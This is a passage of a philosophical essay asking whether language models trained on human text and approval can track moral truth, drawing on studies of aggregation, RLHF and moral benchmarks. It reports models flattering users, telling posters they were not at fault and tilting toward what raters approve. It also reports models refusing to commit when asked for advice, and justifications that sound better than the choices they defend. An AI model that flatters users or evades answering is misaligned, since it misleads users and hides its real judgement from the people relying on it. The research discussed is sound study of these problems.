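A model trained on these writers could predict much of what they wrote from the single claim that Black people were like children. If the corpus also included abolitionists' writings, the model would learn a second system, and compression would not reveal which one was right.

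Someone might reply, in the spirit of Queloz's detective, that slavery's defenders also held beliefs that conflicted with slavery, such as that workers deserve their wages and that parents should not lose their children. One of Krestnikov's experiments gives this reply some support. When problems with a consistent false rule included cross-checks from other areas of mathematics, the models favoured the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. Krestnikov reported only the pairwise test for this experiment, so the result is tentative.

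Cross-checks would probably show that some of the ideology's factual claims were false. The life of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and published his life story in 1845, was hard to reconcile with the claim that Black people couldn't govern themselves. But a slaveholder could give up that claim and still believe that some people may own others. He could also accept everything about wages and children and add "except for slaves", an exception that adds very little length.

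### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun training language models only on text from before a certain date, which provides a rough check on whether a period's shared mistakes survive training. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a Classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters produced a stock antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. One with 349 million parameters imitated demographic analysis, with made-up numbers that didn't add up. These are single samples, and the prompt named the topic. Given a neutral newspaper opening, the larger model produced a birth notice.

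A much larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern model and guess whether their model would judge various contested situations good, bad or neither. Afterwards, those who had talked to Talkie were less inclined than the others to think that people used to be more moral. This suggests that they found its verdicts worse than they had expected. But Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

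All this is weak evidence that compression keeps shared errors. A better test would compare a model's judgments on an issue such as the subjection of women with the mix of opinions in its corpus. If the model were noticeably more egalitarian than its sources, training would have removed some of the error. Researchers could measure the opinions in the corpus with methods like those of *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020), which used historical text to trace changing attitudes to slavery.

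### Whether moral truths form a system

Krestnikov's correct solutions all followed from the rules of mathematics. The hopeful argument works only if moral truths are connected in a similar way, and Queloz thinks there are good reasons to doubt that they are. He draws on value pluralism, a view associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are several distinct values, that some conflict by their nature, and that they share no common unit for weighing one against another. They conclude that we shouldn't expect truths about values to fit together into a system.

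Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her novel, which you found dreadful. Honesty gives you a reason to tell her, and kindness a reason not to. This conflict is no reason to doubt that either matters, and whichever you choose, you may rightly regret what you gave up. By contrast, if one map put Paris west of Prague and another put it east, you would know that one of them was mistaken and trust both less until you found out which.

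If pluralists are right, a model will find it harder to fill gaps in moral text, because it can't infer the missing truths from the others as it could with Rescher's grid. Removing contradictions could also make the model less accurate, because some of the conflicts are real. Queloz discusses a model called Kaleido, which is designed to preserve such conflicts. Given a case such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it lists the values on each side and scores how relevant each one is. Queloz thinks this can be useful, but that Kaleido is no better able than other models to go beyond its training data.

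Kantians and utilitarians disagree with the pluralists. On the Kantian view that Queloz describes, nobody can have a duty they can't fulfil, so if two apparent duties conflict, at least one isn't a real duty. Utilitarians think only one thing matters in the end, such as the satisfaction of people's preferences, and that honesty and kindness matter only because they promote it. Both views imply that moral truths form a system, and perhaps a compact one.

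Even pluralists can accept that moral judgments have some structure. Most moral philosophers believe that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so anyone who condemns one theft and excuses another has to point to a difference between them. This constraint could help a learner catch careless mistakes, but it helps much less with prejudice, because a prejudiced writer can always point to a difference.

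Even if the moral truths form a compact system, compactness alone wouldn't identify it, because false systems can be just as compact. Egoism, the view that everyone should do whatever is best for themselves, is as short to state as utilitarianism, and they can't both be true. To choose between them, a learner would have to see which better fits people's verdicts on particular cases, but those verdicts contain the shared errors that compression was supposed to remove.

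### Questions that nobody has answered

When a corpus contains no verdicts on a question, a model has to extend a pattern from other cases, and a pattern can fit every known case and still fail on the next. For example, if you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the greatest number of regions you can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. The number doubles each time, so you would expect six points to give 32, but the maximum is 31.

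Moral patterns can mislead in the same way, and we can't check them by counting. Someone might ask a model trained on text up to 1913 whether surgeons may transplant a dead man's heart into a dying patient. Its corpus would contain plenty of horror at grave-robbers who supplied anatomy schools and plenty of praise for doctors who saved lives. "Leave the dead in peace" and "save a life if you can" would each fit most of what people had written, but they give opposite answers here.

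*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913 and suggests testing how such models react to later events. Someone could compare this model's answer about heart transplants with what most people came to think after surgeons began performing them in 1967. That would measure agreement with later people, not moral accuracy, but it would at least show which pattern the model extended. Luo and colleagues say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Nearly 98% of its corpus comes from Harvard's library collections, and a model trained on another library's collections might answer differently.

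Human reliability may explain why most of the verdicts in a corpus are right. It can also explain why a model is right about cases nobody has judged, such as the octopus in the bucket, but only if the model has learned to respond to what made the human verdicts right.

Human judgment has a similar limit. On third-factor accounts, evolution shaped what people think about food, children and neighbours, but it is much less clear why anyone would be reliable about how many people should exist in ten thousand years. If people have no link to the moral facts on such questions, a model can't inherit reliability about them from human text.

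A model may not have learned one consistent pattern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments, and a 2022 study in which a model's justifications varied with the apparent identity of the person asking. Newer models may be more consistent, but if such gaps remain, the answer to a new question could depend on whether someone asks about the principle or describes a case.

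There are also questions that other people's testimony could never fully settle. Queloz gives the example of choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. Once someone has listed and weighed everything that counts for and against each career, she still has to decide which considerations matter most to her, and she may find out only by deciding. An adviser, human or artificial, can help with the list, but Queloz thinks she has to make that decision herself.

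## What happens when many people's moral views are averaged

Compression can leave people's shared moral mistakes in place, but averaging the views of the millions of writers in a corpus might cancel out some mistakes. The best-known theorem about this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

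With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their votes independent, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. In an extreme case, 50 of the 101 voters copy a 51st, and the majority is right only as often as that one person, 60% of the time.

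People's moral views have many shared causes, including religions, schools and evolution, which might help on some questions and mislead on others. Suppose that on 80% of moral questions each person is right with probability 0.7, but on the other 20% a shared bias lowers this to 0.3. Suppose also that people's votes are otherwise independent.

| | Ordinary questions (80%) | Questions with a shared bias (20%) | All questions |
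|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| A very large majority | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | About 80% |

The majority vote is right far more often than any single voter, but it is wrong about every question in the biased fifth, even though three in ten people answer each of those questions correctly. If evolution biased people against outsiders, as Skarsaune suggests, questions about foreigners may be in that fifth.

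Adding more voters doesn't help. The encyclopedia describes a later jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. In this theorem, as the group grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. In our example, that limit is 80%.

### How a model takes a vote

A language model that has learned a mixture of moral views can still give the majority's verdict almost every time. In the earlier example, 70% of writers condemned reading a teenager's diary, and training pushed the model to give "wrong" a probability of 70%. How often it answers "wrong" depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words with the probabilities it learned, so it excuses the parent 30% of the time. Lower temperatures make the most likely word even more likely. At 0.5, the probability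 of "wrong" rises to about 84%, and at 0.1 it is over 99.9%.

A language model sampled at a very low temperature gives the majority's moral view only if people who agree also use the same words. Suppose 25% of writers call reading someone's diary "wrong", 20% call it "cruel", 15% call it "sneaky" and 40% call it "fine". Most of them condemn it, but the model would output "fine" because that is the most common single word.

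Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a model can outperform every expert it imitates in this way. In their setting, all the experts answer the same questions equally often. A model sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it can, provided that the commonest answers are good enough. (The economist Tom Cunningham had described ways in which an imitator could beat the people it imitates a year earlier.)

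Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small transformers on the moves of games from the website Lichess, without telling them the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another saw only games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a typical player would make. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

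A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than those players. The moves in its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues think there were too few differing mistakes to cancel out. They also stress that cancelling mistakes gives no evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not.

We know that the chess models outplayed the people whose games they were trained on because every chess game has a result. If a language model were more accurate about morality than the people who wrote its training text, we would have no comparable way to tell, so we would need some other reason to think that the writers' mistakes had cancelled out.

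### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three such ways and tested each with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places.

In skill denoising, experts make unrelated mistakes, so the most common answer is right. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing still answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities. A yes-or-no moral question has only one wrong answer, so if people were right only 20% of the time, most of them would give that answer and the model would repeat it every time.

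In skill selection, experts know about different subjects and write mostly about what they know. A model could answer almost every question when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they rarely wrote about anything else. For two writers, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how good a writer's answer to a question is, g is that writer's share of the text about it, and E is the average over questions. In words, whoever has the better answer must tend to write more.

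Skill generalisation combines what different experts know. If one writer says who founded a town and another says where that person was born, a model might work out the birthplace of the town's founder. This was much harder, and a model answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. Its score rose to over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

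Denoising can remove scattered moral errors, such as a writer's misreading of a story, but not errors that many people share. Abreu and colleagues say that the errors of non-experts are "rarely uncorrelated" even on ordinary subjects.

It seems doubtful that people who write more about morality are better judges of it. Lawyers write a lot about law because it is their job, and clients may notice if they are wrong. But people often write about morality because they are angry or have something to defend, and neither makes them more likely to be right. Those who write more can even be systematically worse judges. For example, slaveholders had the leisure to write at length about slavery, while the people they enslaved were often kept from learning to read.

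I expect generalisation to be the most useful for morality. The model that combined a biologist's report about lobsters with another writer's principle about needless pain did something like this. But the conclusion is only as good as the principle behind it. If most writers in the corpus say that animal pain doesn't matter, a model could combine that view with the same report and conclude, by equally good reasoning, that boiling lobsters alive is not wrong. Abreu and colleagues could count their model's mistakes because they had invented the correct answers.

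### Whose views a corpus counts

Condorcet gave each person one vote, but training gives people more weight the more they write. Someone who posted ten comments a day for ten years would be counted more than 36,000 times, and someone who never wrote anything wouldn't be counted at all.

When some people write more than others, a minority view can make up most of the text. Suppose 70 people in a town of 100 correctly think it is wrong to hit children, and the other 30, who disagree, each post three times as many comments. The 30 then write 90 comments for every 70 from their neighbours, or about 56% of the total. Low-temperature sampling from a model trained on these comments would give the wrong answer, even though a vote of the townspeople would give the right one.

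Giving everyone's views equal weight isn't always best. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 79% of the time, so it would be better to ask the first judge alone. Developers do change how much different texts count in training, for instance by removing duplicates or repeating sources they consider good. But they can't identify moral experts by their results, so they have no direct way to weight moral views by reliability.

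Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. On both surveys, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This tendency was as strong in the Chinese models as in the American ones on one survey, and only slightly weaker on the other. One possible reason is the amount of English text in their training data, which *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions as a source of Western bias.

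Models don't reflect all Americans equally, either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' responses to 116 moral vignettes with those of a nationally representative American sample. Most models gave care and fairness more weight relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity than people did. American liberals also tend to emphasise care and fairness.

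A newer audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), compared three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas in ten countries with survey data. Overall, the answers were more individualist than the views of the people surveyed, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. Japan was the only country for which the answers were less individualist, apparently because the models relied on a traditional stereotype of the Japanese.

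None of these studies shows that the models are less morally accurate than they would have been if their training text had given different weight to each society. A moral realist has to allow that some societies may be closer to the truth than others, at least on some questions. If American liberals are right to care less about sanctity, the skew might even make the models more accurate. But how much text a society produces depends on its wealth, internet access and language, and connecting any of these to moral reliability would require a further argument.

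Consulting several models adds few independent opinions. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to people and to models, including three leading ones from different companies. Those three matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. Any two of them agreed 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for people. The models' reasons were also more alike. When the models judged everyday acts to be wrong, the principles they cited overlapped by 69% on average, compared with 42% for people. A user who gets the same verdict from all three models may therefore learn little more than she would from one.

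### When majorities contradict themselves

So far we have treated moral questions separately, but many are linked, and a majority vote on each can produce a combination of answers that makes no sense. Suppose three people consider fishing for sport.

| | Fish can suffer | If fish can suffer, fishing for sport is wrong | Fishing for sport is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
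| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Anna, Ben and Carla each have consistent views. Most of them think that fish can suffer, most think that fishing for sport is wrong if fish can suffer, and most think that fishing for sport isn't wrong. None of them holds all three views, and at least one of the three must be false. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit discuss their 2002 proof that no way of combining people's judgments will always give a consistent result while also meeting some modest conditions, such as treating everyone's judgments alike and deciding every question by the same rule.

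A model that gave the most common answer to each question could contradict itself in the same way. If the questions were asked in separate conversations, it would give the three answers in the bottom row. If one person asked all three in turn, the model might change its last answer to fit the first two. But if she first asked whether fishing for sport was wrong, it would answer no and might then deny that fish suffer, so its moral view would depend on the order of her questions. Such contradictions may be one reason researchers have found gaps between models' general principles and their judgments about particular cases.

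If Anna, Ben or Carla is right about all three questions, the majority is right about two of them. So a vote can get most questions right and still leave a model with an overall position that no thoughtful person would accept.

### When judges rank the answers

Approval training also pools people's views. Developers often ask many judges to choose between pairs of answers and then train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, u. The standard method assumes that a judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

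e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

so that a higher score means a greater chance of winning. But judges differ, and the reward model usually isn't told who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores then rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule on which an option's score is its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that judges compare every pair equally often.

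Suppose a man asks a chatbot what to say to his dying mother, who wants him to promise never to sell the family farm. He expects he will have to sell it. The chatbot could suggest that he gently refuse, promise to try, or promise outright. Of 100 judges, 60 care most about honesty and rank the answers in that order. The other 40 care most about comforting her, so they rank "promise to try" first, "promise outright" second and "gently refuse" last.

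| Answer | Judges who prefer it to each alternative | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Gently refuse | 60% over trying, 60% over promising outright | 60% |
| Promise to try | 40% over refusing, 100% over promising outright | 70% |
| Promise outright | 40% over refusing, 0% over trying | 20% |

Most judges think he should gently refuse, but the reward model gives "promise to try" the highest score. No judge ranks promising outright first, but if the chatbot hadn't suggested it, "gently refuse" would have won by 60% to 40%.

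This could be good or bad for moral accuracy. The Borda count tends to favour compromises that few people strongly oppose, which would help if the majority's favourite were a serious mistake. But if the honest majority is right about the farm, the reward model has learned the wrong answer even though most of the judges were right.

Choices between pairs also leave out how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This saves the majority a little reading but could leave some poorer students unable to see how they could afford college.

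A score that added up the benefits would keep the information about grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such a score from choices alone. They also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so developers can at least see where the judges may disagree.

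### Minorities who are right

The poorer students were a minority with good reason to want a different answer, and moral reformers often start out in a similar position. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. Most people in Britain today would agree with him, but a large majority of his contemporaries would have voted against him. Averaging seems to discard the views a model most needs to learn from to avoid its society's mistakes.

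A defender of language models can reply that minority views have not been erased, because a model has to learn them to predict what the people who hold them write. Low-temperature sampling only stops the model from producing those views unprompted, so users can still ask for them.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts and reasons with people's on 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum. The models reproduced the spread of verdicts well only when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the share of people's by about 34 percentage points on average, often because a model kept giving the same verdict. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most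 common. The models were sampled at a temperature of 1, at which a model that simply predicted the forum would have reproduced its disagreements, so low-temperature sampling can't be the whole explanation.

Russo and colleagues then gave the models lists of values that people tend to mention when discussing each topic. This brought the models' verdicts 64% closer to people's on the researchers' measure. So models can express a wider range of views than they usually do. But the researchers took the lists from what people on the forum had said. Telling a model to answer as a commenter of a certain age and gender didn't improve on the best models' ordinary answers.

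Asking a model for another country's views doesn't work very well either. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, putting the questions in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese only slightly reduced its resemblance to Americans. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with surveys of about 90,000 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped the others, especially those in the Middle East, so a user who asks for a minority's opinion may get the majority's stereotype of it.

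Some views aren't in the training text at all. Bentham never published his essay, which first appeared in print in 1978, so no prompt could have retrieved it from a model trained on the books of his time.

Even when a model has learned the correct minority view, a user has to know to ask for it. Someone in 1785 who asked such a model for unpopular opinions about criminal law might have received arguments for hanging more people as well as for hanging fewer. If she had asked for the best case on each side, she might well have formed a better opinion than her neighbours. But she would not have learned from the model which minority was right, so her improvement would have depended partly on her own moral judgement.

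## How training for human approval changes moral judgements

A model that imitates its training text will seldom express a view that few people have written down, even if the view is correct. Approval training could make that view the model's usual answer, because human raters may prefer it when they see it next to the common one. But raters may also prefer a mistaken answer, in which case training can make a common correct answer rare.

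Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's wedding to watch a football match, and asks if he did anything wrong. Assume the right answer is yes. After imitation training, the chatbot gives that answer with a probability of 0.70, and otherwise flatters him by saying that he has every right to put himself first. Judges compare answers like these, and a reward model trained on their choices gives each answer a score, r. When one answer scores one unit higher than another, judges choose it about 73% of the time.

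Developers then train the model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from its old probabilities. The best balance between the two is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where β sets how closely the model stays to its start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the usual name for approval training with human judges. (Their β is the inverse of this one.) Actual training only approximates the formula.

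If β is 0.5, a lead of one unit multiplies an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4. When judges favour the flattering answer by one unit, the probability of the true answer falls from 0.70 to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 7.4), or about 0.24. When they favour the true answer by one unit, its probability rises to about 0.95.

| β | True answer, if judges favour the flattering one | True answer, if judges favour the true one |
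|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Training for human approval can strengthen an inherited link or break it, depending on what the judges approve of. A modest bias in the judges is enough to do damage. With β at 0.5, the flattering answer becomes more likely than the alternative if judges choose it just over 60% of the time.

Approval training changes the probability of an answer much less when the model already gives that answer almost every time. If the probability of the true answer had started at 0.99, it would have fallen only to 0.93. Approval training is therefore unlikely to make a model endorse torturing cats. It has the most influence on questions that the people who wrote the corpus disagreed about.

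### Why approval might break the link

From this we can build an argument that approval training severs whatever link a model has inherited:

1. Approval training rewards answers for seeming right to a judge.
2. An answer can seem right without being right.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, including the features that make wrong answers seem right.
4. So the harder developers train for approval, the less a model's answers have to do with the moral facts.

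A moral realist has to accept premise 2, since she believes moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. Premise 3 is also plausible, at least for errors that judges share, since errors that vary from judge to judge have little effect on the scores.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very appealing bad answers can matter more than the average score. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest or to flatter. Every honest answer scores 1. Judges see through 19 in 20 flattering answers, which score 0, but the twentieth wins them over and scores 4, so flattering answers average 0.2. Light training (β = 2) reduces the share of flattering answers from 50% to 44%. Stronger training raises it instead, to 58% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5, where nearly all the flattering answers are the kind that score 4. A developer who checked the model only after light training would think that training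 for approval was making it more honest.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because training also strengthens the features that make right answers seem right. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.70 on the right answer to every question, and β is 0.5. On each question, judges favour either the right answer or the wrong one by one unit. If they favour the right answer on 80% of the questions, the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. If they favour it on only 60%, its accuracy falls to 66%. With heavier training in this example, the model's accuracy depends less on the reliability of the people who wrote the corpus and more on that of the judges. It approaches the percentage of questions on which the judges favour the right answer, whatever the model's starting accuracy.

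### What a judge's approval is based on

There is some reason to hope that judges are reliable. A judge deciding whether the man treated his sister badly is making a moral judgement, using much the same abilities as someone writing about the wedding online. If human moral judgements are linked to moral truth, hers may be too. On a third-factor account, the sister's distress would help cause the judge to disapprove of the flattering answer, just as it would help cause anyone else to disapprove of the man.

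The paid judge may even do better than the average writer, because many people who write about family weddings are angry with their families and she has no part in the quarrel. She also only has to compare two answers, which is easier than writing a good one. Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that we should judge conduct as an impartial spectator would, and a stranger reading about somebody else's sister is closer to that position than the man is.

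However, the judge is approving an answer, not the act it discusses, so the answer's tact or good organisation may sway her. Some developers also train models on users' reactions, in which case the judge may be the man himself, who is far from impartial.

### Whether approval could be a third factor

Approval certainly shapes the model's moral verdicts, but to be a third factor rather than another step in the chain, it would also have to shape the moral facts. It could do so if an act were right because people would approve of it after full reflection, but realists reject that kind of view. The view would also be little help to developers, whose judges may have only a minute or two for each pair of answers.

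Approval might still be connected to a few moral facts as a third-factor account requires. Suppose a widow asks for help with a eulogy and approves of the reply because it comforts her. If comfort is usually good for the person who feels it, as Skarsaune's view suggests, then her comfort makes the reply good and also causes her approval. Her comfort is the third factor, and it affects the model through her approval.

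But the rater's approval reflects how the reply affects her. The man who skipped the wedding may also find it comforting to read that he did nothing wrong, but his comfort doesn't make it true. Whether he did wrong depends partly on his sister's feelings, and she isn't there to rate the answer.

Human approval would link a model's moral verdicts to the moral facts only if it depended on how an act affected everyone, including people outside the conversation. It would also have to reflect those effects when judges saw answers unlike any they had seen before, because training favours whatever scores well, however unusual. A judge who can spot ordinary flattery may still be misled by an unfamiliar kind of answer.

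### Models that side with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Early studies, mostly from 2022 to 2024, focused on claims that users stated outright, such as that Nice is the capital of France. They found that some kinds of sycophancy became more common after training for human approval. More recent work has looked at cases in which users describe what they did and hope to hear that it was fine.

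In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user was doing 47% more often than human advisers did.

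The forum's verdict isn't a moral fact, and the 51% doesn't mean that models are wrong half the time. It also doesn't show how much worse they are than individual people, some of whom must have sided with the posters too. The experiment in which Cheng and colleagues showed people both kinds of answer is more relevant to the severance argument.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much sycophancy changed participants' average answers on seven-point scales.

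| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers trained a model on ratings like these, the flattering answer would have the higher r. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. We would expect this kind of bias if only the user's approval counted. The experiments show that approval training could have made the 11 models sycophantic, but they don't show that it did.

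Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when a model agrees with the user, by just enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false view. If a user thinks Nice is the capital of France, a developer can look it up. To apply this penalty in the case of the man who skipped the wedding, a developer would first have to decide that he was wrong, and could base that decision only on people's moral beliefs.

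### Advice that changes with the question

We can sometimes tell that a model's moral advice is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. If a model answers "no" to both "do you leave the call to help?" and "do you stay on the call?", you can't follow its advice. If one choice is right and the other wrong, exactly one of the two answers is mistaken. A model that did this on 20 dilemmas out of 100 would be wrong on at least 20 of its 200 answers. Researchers have no neutral measure of moral accuracy, but they can sometimes use such contradictions to put an upper limit on it.

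Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. They first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, and later used reworded dilemmas and everyday ones from Reddit with two further groups of 474 and 491 people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the bias in the Reddit dilemmas was 9.8% to 33.7% for the models, compared with an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people.

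The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. According to 404 Media, the models chose to help others 99.25% of the time on average when helping meant leaving things as they were, but only about half the time when it meant doing something. People helped about half the time in both cases. This omission bias is less clearly a mistake than giving advice that depends on whether the question asks about leaving or staying. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and if they are right, a model that is reluctant to act may sometimes be more accurate than people are.

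*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. One had only been through the first stage of training. Developers had fine-tuned another as a chatbot, and researchers had fine-tuned the third, called Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Centaur was free of them, so further training doesn't automatically produce these biases, and what the training rewards seems to matter.

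Cheung and colleagues conclude only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots. This caution is sensible, because they compared versions of a single model, and turning a model into a chatbot involves both imitating example answers and training for approval. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Training for approval could plausibly be responsible, since one judge may find "no, don't leave the call" prudent and another may find "no, don't stay on the call" kind, without either seeing the contradiction. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to detect such biases.

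Later training may also hide a model's judgement without changing it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed fewer people. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when the prompt merely named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", but 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from answers to the first question in which GPT-4o refused to choose or didn't commit to either side. Himmelreich thinks that asking for advice triggered the model's safety training.

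This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also said yes every time when the prompt described the problem in full and, it seems, still asked for advice. The two questions also aren't quite equivalent, since something can be permissible even if you shouldn't do it. But the results are a good reason to distrust any study that asks its moral questions in only one way. The date made a difference too, as GPT-4o had said yes to the first question 30% of the time nine days earlier.

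### Reasons that sound better than the choice

Judges usually see a model's reasons along with its verdict, and good reasons can make a bad verdict look better. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Machine judges then classified the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying universal principles.

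The judges put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues place only about 20% of people. Some models gave these high-stage justifications for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that approval training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning as they do, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

If they are right, approval training could weaken the link in a way judges would struggle to notice. A judge who approves of an answer for its moving language about human dignity also rewards the choice in it, whether or not that choice respects anyone's dignity. Approval can even depend on who the judge thinks wrote the answer. In *A moral Turing test*, which included the much older GPT-3.5, people agreed more with moral justifications they thought a person had written, whoever the real author was.

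But the evidence for moral ventriloquism is thin. Across all 13 models, reasons mostly matched choices, and the mismatch was clearest in three mid-sized models. Kohlberg meant his stages to classify reasons, and someone at almost any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it alone, so it is debatable whether a choice can belong to a stage. Kasat and colleagues also didn't compare the same models before and after approval training. They found that the type of training made no significant difference to a model's average stage, and they accept that their findings are correlational. A model specialised for programming did use a noticeably poorer moral vocabulary than the general chatbots, which is suggestive.

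### Written principles and machine judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers now leave much of the rating to AI models. One influential method is Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. They wrote a list of principles and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using them. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human judgements about which answers were less harmful.

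A machine judge adds a step between the moral facts and the final model. Unless it can work out moral truths for itself, its only information about them comes from human text and earlier human judges.

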